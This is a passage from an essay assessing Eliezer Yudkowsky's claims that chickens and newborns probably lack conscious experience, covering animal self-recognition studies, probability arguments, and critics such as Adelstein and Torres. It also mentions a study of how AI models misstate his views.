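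A child can fail the mirror test for reasons that have little to do with self-awareness. In 2011, Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that only two of 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and six years passed a version of it. Many of the others were old enough to talk about themselves, so their failure does not show that they lacked a self-model. They may have been unfamiliar with the procedure, or unsure whether they were allowed to touch the mark. Animals can fail because they rely on smell more than sight, or because they do not care about a spot of dye.

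Researchers have therefore designed tests that suit particular species. Roosters that see a bird of prey usually give an alarm call if another chicken is nearby, but tend to stay silent if they are alone. In 2023, Sonja Hillemacher and colleagues showed roosters the silhouette of a hawk overhead. The birds called often when they could see another rooster, but in front of a mirror they called about as rarely as when alone. This suggests that they did not take the reflection for another bird, although they had failed the standard mark test. They may have recognised themselves, or they may have found the reflection too strange to treat as a companion because it copied their every movement. Garter snakes can recognise their own scent, according to Animal Ethics' *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness stresses the ethical implications*.

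The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, has apparently passed the mirror test. In a 2019 study, Masanori Kohda and colleagues put a brown mark on the throats of four wrasse, visible to the fish only in a mirror. Three of them scraped their throats against the bottom of the tank after looking at their reflections. They did not do this when the mark was transparent or there was no mirror. Later experiments with more fish gave similar results. Gallup was not convinced, partly because the mark resembled a parasite, which these fish are especially likely to notice.

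If the mirror test were a test of consciousness, a wrasse would qualify as conscious and a one-year-old child would not. This is less of a problem for Yudkowsky than for people who use the test that way, because he thinks experience requires a mind to represent itself, whereas recognising a body in a mirror requires some representation of that body. A fish might represent its body without representing its mind, and a rooster or a baby might represent some of its own mental states without understanding mirrors. Even a clear pass or failure would therefore be little evidence about the kind of self-model he means.

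Tests of whether a creature monitors its own judgements are closer to what Yudkowsky means by reflectivity. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* describes an experiment in which 55 twelve-month-olds saw a face appear briefly on one side of a screen. Once the infants had looked to one side, the researchers measured how long they kept looking there for the face to return. This time depended on whether the infants had chosen the correct side, and their brains showed signs of detecting errors. The results suggest that infants monitor some of their own mental states well before they pass the mirror test. They do not show that newborns can do the same, or that this is the kind of reflectivity Yudkowsky considers necessary.

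### How sure anyone can be

In the 2014 debate, Rob Wiblin objected that nobody knows enough to assume animals lack experience, because many possibilities remain open. He accepted that an inner listener might be necessary for experience and might have evolved only shortly before humans did. But he thought consciousness might also be so basic that everything has some of it. He told Yudkowsky to admit that he did not know whether pigs have what experience requires, because he had not really looked into it.

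Yudkowsky called his theory the best so far. He told his critics that he might not be certain, but he would not change his mind because of "your claim to be even more ignorant". He was partly right, because one person's ignorance does not refute another person's argument.

The reply still does not justify near-certainty, because even the best available theory may not be very likely to be true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a probability of 60% to his theory, which implies that chickens feel nothing, and that there is a 75% chance they feel pain if the theory is wrong. The overall probability that chickens feel pain is then 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%. To bring it below 1%, he would need to be almost 99% sure of his theory, unless he also thought that most of the alternatives rule out pain in chickens. Many alternatives do not, including some versions of global workspace theory and integrated information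 theory, which allow for experience in a wide range of animals.

People can also have good evidence that something happens before they can explain it. Yudkowsky's critic at Bentham's Bulldog points out that people knew apples fall long before they had a theory of gravity. The comparison is imperfect, since anyone can watch an apple fall and nobody can observe a chicken's pain directly. But it shows why critics can reasonably doubt Yudkowsky's theory of consciousness without having a complete one of their own.

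The exact probability matters because people slaughter roughly 75 billion chickens a year. If there is a 1% chance that chickens can feel pain, the expected number that can is 750 million a year. Even if a chicken's suffering counted for only a hundredth as much as a human's, that would be equivalent to the suffering of 7.5 million people. This calculation assumes that a 1% risk that all 75 billion can suffer is as serious as the certainty that 750 million can.

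Yudkowsky could object that this kind of reasoning would let any far-fetched possibility dominate people's decisions if the numbers were large enough, a problem he has written about under the name "Pascal's mugging". But a 1% chance is not far-fetched in that sense, and people routinely take precautions against much smaller risks, for example by wearing a seat belt on a short drive. He could still reject the 1% figure as too high, but he has not published a probability for chickens.

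## How the claims have been used against Yudkowsky

Whether Yudkowsky is wrong about chickens and babies is a separate question from what being wrong would imply about him. Critics have cited the claims as proof that he is overconfident and as a reason to ignore his warnings about AI, and at least one blames the claims for harm to animals.

### The charge of overconfidence

The most detailed attack is *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, which Matthew Adelstein published on his blog, Bentham's Bulldog, in August 2023. He also posted it on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Adelstein, then an undergraduate, had been a great fan of Yudkowsky about two years earlier. He wrote that Yudkowsky sounded persuasive on subjects Adelstein knew nothing about, such as quantum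 physics, but was almost always wrong on those Adelstein did know. He concluded that readers should not defer much to Yudkowsky on any subject.

Adelstein's three main examples were Yudkowsky's argument against zombies, his theory of rational choice (functional decision theory), and his views on animal consciousness. Adelstein thought the last might be the most extreme case of "an egregious error backed up by wild overconfidence".

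Adelstein objected partly to how Yudkowsky had argued. In the 2014 debate, David Pearce warned Yudkowsky against being so confident when almost all the experts disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that he guessed their research would show only that humans and pigs share emotional brain areas. Adelstein took this as an admission that Yudkowsky had not read the research, and called it "the gravest of epistemic sins". The guess fits Panksepp's work fairly well but not that of Seth, Baars and Edelman, and Yudkowsky could not have judged their evidence without reading it.

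Adelstein was also angry about Yudkowsky's condescension. Yudkowsky had written that a reasonable third party could follow his reasoning, but that some people could not, including anyone who "maintains some doubt about physicalism", the view that everything is physical. David Chalmers and other leading philosophers of mind reject physicalism altogether.

Much of this dispute is about confidence, as Adelstein's own estimates show. His essay gives a 92% chance that almost all mammals are conscious, 80% for almost all reptiles, 60% for fish and 30% for insects. He called Yudkowsky's view "legitimately crazy" while leaving an 8% chance that a good many mammals have no experiences. He soon decided that the essay's tone was "not ideal" and rewrote much of it.

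Yudkowsky replied on the EA Forum but did not discuss animals. He defended his position on zombies and a claim about the brain's energy efficiency, and complained that Adelstein had opened with personal attacks before giving any arguments to support them. Believing he had refuted the first points, he declined to answer the others in detail. He told readers to treat Adelstein's early mistakes as evidence that the rest "would be no better", the same kind of inference Adelstein had made about him.

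Several readers thought that Yudkowsky was overconfident about animals but that Adelstein had proved less than he claimed. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that Adelstein had not shown that animals are conscious, so he had shown only that Yudkowsky was overconfident, not that he was wrong. Another disagreed with Yudkowsky about animals but called the view "a random thing" he had said on Facebook and Twitter and never argued for. This commenter didn't object to that, because people form most of their beliefs without defending them in public. But Yudkowsky did argue for the view in 2014, though he left out much of the theory behind it, and he said that some people who disagreed were incapable of following him.

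A commenter on the EA Forum with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness also found Yudkowsky far too confident. The commenter called the view an extreme minority position but said that at least one serious expert, Peter Carruthers, has held it. In the commenter's opinion, holding such a view does not make Yudkowsky a crank, but it should have made him more cautious.

### The claim that he influenced what people eat

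Adelstein also thinks the claims do harm. He wrote in the same essay that he had heard "lots of people" say they were not vegan because of Yudkowsky's views on animal consciousness.

This is weak evidence. Adelstein did not name any of these people or say how many there were, and he spent a lot of time among Yudkowsky's followers. People who eat meat also have a motive to repeat an argument that animals feel nothing, so for some of them it may be just an excuse. Showing that Yudkowsky changed anyone's diet would require finding people who stopped being vegan after reading him, or who would have become vegan if they hadn't read him.

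Most people eat meat without having heard of Yudkowsky. A 2020 survey of English-language philosophers, many of whom know the arguments against eating meat, found that 48% thought eating animals was permissible in ordinary circumstances and 45% thought it was not. In another EA Forum discussion, a reader cited these figures to argue that critics were overestimating Yudkowsky's influence. The critic answered that rationalists would talk about animal welfare differently if Yudkowsky were an animal activist. That is plausible, given how many of them grew up reading him, but it doesn't show how many would eat differently.

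### The reaction of November 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods will kill everyone. The book became a New York Times bestseller. When Yudkowsky's post about chickens spread two months later, many of the people mocking it probably knew him from those warnings.

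Adelstein wrote in his response, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense*, that many people concluded that someone with such "nutty views on animal consciousness" was not worth taking seriously on other subjects. Adelstein thought the view was "completely ridiculous", but he rejected this conclusion. He pointed out that the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Toby Ord, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton are also very worried about AI and are not cranks.

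This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore AI risk altogether. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's own position, because someone can be very worried about AI without being nearly certain of disaster. Ord, for example, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. A reader who thought disaster was almost inevitable because Yudkowsky said so could reasonably become less sure after learning how confident he is about chicken consciousness.

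How much one strange view should lower a reader's confidence in Yudkowsky's judgement depends on how often people with good judgement hold strange views. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that his judgement is good, and that among writers who cover as many subjects as he does, 60% of those with good judgement hold at least one view this odd, compared with 90% of those with bad judgement. Learning of his view on chickens should then lower the reader's estimate from 50% to 40%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why one odd opinion is weak evidence about someone who has published so many.

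The claims about chickens, newborns and adults absorbed in something should also count as one odd opinion, not three. Rival Voices spent a day trying to make sense of the position and found it implausible but coherent, because the strange conclusions all come from the premise about self-models. If that premise is wrong, Yudkowsky has made one mistake and drawn several conclusions from it.

Critics also picked this example because it was odd. One reader of Adelstein's 2023 essay objected that three disputed questions in philosophy could not show that anyone was "frequently" wrong, and asked for clearer errors, such as putting the population of China at 100 million. Another replied that these were among the subjects Yudkowsky was best known for discussing.

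Yudkowsky's old forecasts are better evidence about his judgement on AI than his claim about chickens, because they concern technology and had deadlines. The chicken claim can't be scored in the same way, since nobody knows whether chickens are conscious. Ben Garfinkel collected some of the forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Until about 1999, when he was around 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. In 2001 he predicted that his own team would build a superintelligence, probably between 2008 and 2010. Garfinkel called his record "at best fairly mixed". Garfinkel also said that he had found the examples by reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and that this was relevant to judging how representative they were.

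Even a poor record only affects how far people should trust Yudkowsky's word, not the arguments in his book, which readers can check for themselves. For example, if he argues that developers cannot reliably control what goals an AI ends up with, a critic has to show that they can, or that it would not matter if they couldn't. His claim about chickens supports neither point. That claim depends much more on his word, because he has never published the full theory behind it.

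Yudkowsky's claims about consciousness may still be relevant to his arguments about AI. In 2014 he trusted his own model of the mind over the opinion of specialists, and he refused to become less confident on the grounds that his critics had no better theory. If he reasons the same way about AI, readers should discount that reasoning too. But a critic would have to show that he does, and most of those who joked about chickens did not try to.

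### Torres and the charge of inhumanity

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies threats to civilisation, counts Yudkowsky among Silicon Valley's "pro-extinctionists", who would let digital beings replace our species. Torres made a longer case that October in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, which attributes a "deeply anti-human worldview" to Yudkowsky and Soares.

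Neither article mentions Yudkowsky's claims about babies or animals. Torres relies on Yudkowsky's statements about posthumans, the enhanced or digital beings that might come after us. Yudkowsky said "I would ultimately make that trade-off" when asked about a case where sacrificing all of humanity was the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. In another conversation he questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once enhanced ones were possible, and compared an ordinary child to "a very crippled child".

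Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares count posthumans as part of humanity, so what they call "human extinction" would not include our species dying out after creating successors. On this reading, the book misleads people who buy it expecting a defence of our species. These remarks would surprise many readers, and it is reasonable to find them repugnant.

However, Torres makes some of Yudkowsky's statements sound worse than they were. The July article leaves out his statement that this is not the trade-off people actually face. The October article includes it, but says he would "happily" make the trade if he had to, which does not mean the same as Yudkowsky's "ultimately." In the conversation about children, Yudkowsky saw a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. That fits poorly with Torres's conclusion that Yudkowsky wants our species eliminated, although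 in the same conversation Yudkowsky mused about clearing all humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park.

Torres has made similar criticisms of effective altruists and rationalists in general, using the acronym TESCREAL for a group of futurist ideologies. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in Asterisk, argues that Torres's main reason for calling them dangerous is their fondness for wild thought experiments. That description fits Yudkowsky's trade-off remark, which answered a hypothetical question, but not his claim about newborns, which is about real babies.

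A critic could still connect that claim to his remarks about posthumans. In both cases Yudkowsky seems to value minds for what they experience rather than for their species, so a happy superintelligence could matter a great deal and a chicken not at all. But many animal advocates accept the same principle and disagree with him only about what chickens feel, so they conclude that chickens matter.

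Torres (2026) has since raised almost the opposite concern, warning in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* that granting moral standing to AI models could become a pretext for neglecting human needs. Yudkowsky's demanding standard for experience would, if anything, make it harder for an AI to gain moral standing.

### What gets lost in paraphrase

Even careful critics have overstated Yudkowsky's views. In 2023 Adelstein wrote that Yudkowsky thought pigs and almost all other animals were "almost certainly not conscious", but by 2025 he had changed this to "probably". In the later essay, Adelstein also treats the mirror test as Yudkowsky's own rule, though it was Soares who had offered it, and only as a rough indicator. Rival Voices wrote that Yudkowsky "embraces" a list of wild consequences, though he had only entertained the one about absorbed adults.

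AI models make similar mistakes. For *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked several leading models, without web search, whether the two men regard current language models as moral patients. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered that they see "zero moral obligation" to worry about the models' welfare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more careful, but also said that Yudkowsky generally does not regard them as moral patients. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered that neither man claims to know. It cited a 2023 TIME article in which Yudkowsky wrote that current AIs were probably imitating talk of self-awareness, but that nobody really knew. He once called GPT-3 "unsentient", but that was a joke about a single, much older model.

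The most damaging mistake would be to take "newborns are probably not conscious" to mean "newborns may be killed". Yudkowsky does not say this in any of the statements quoted above, and he opposed causing newborns pain. His comment about "sufficiently young babies", posted under the story of Solomon, could look sinister, but he was praising a reader who sided with the woman trying to save the baby.

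Yudkowsky's stated reason for not hurting newborns is the effect on their later experiences. This does not settle whether killing one painlessly would be wrong, since a child who dies has no later experiences. But someone who shares his view of newborns can still oppose killing them, because it would deprive them of their future lives and devastate their parents. Yudkowsky may well agree, but he does not address this in his remarks about consciousness, and critics should not attribute an answer to him.
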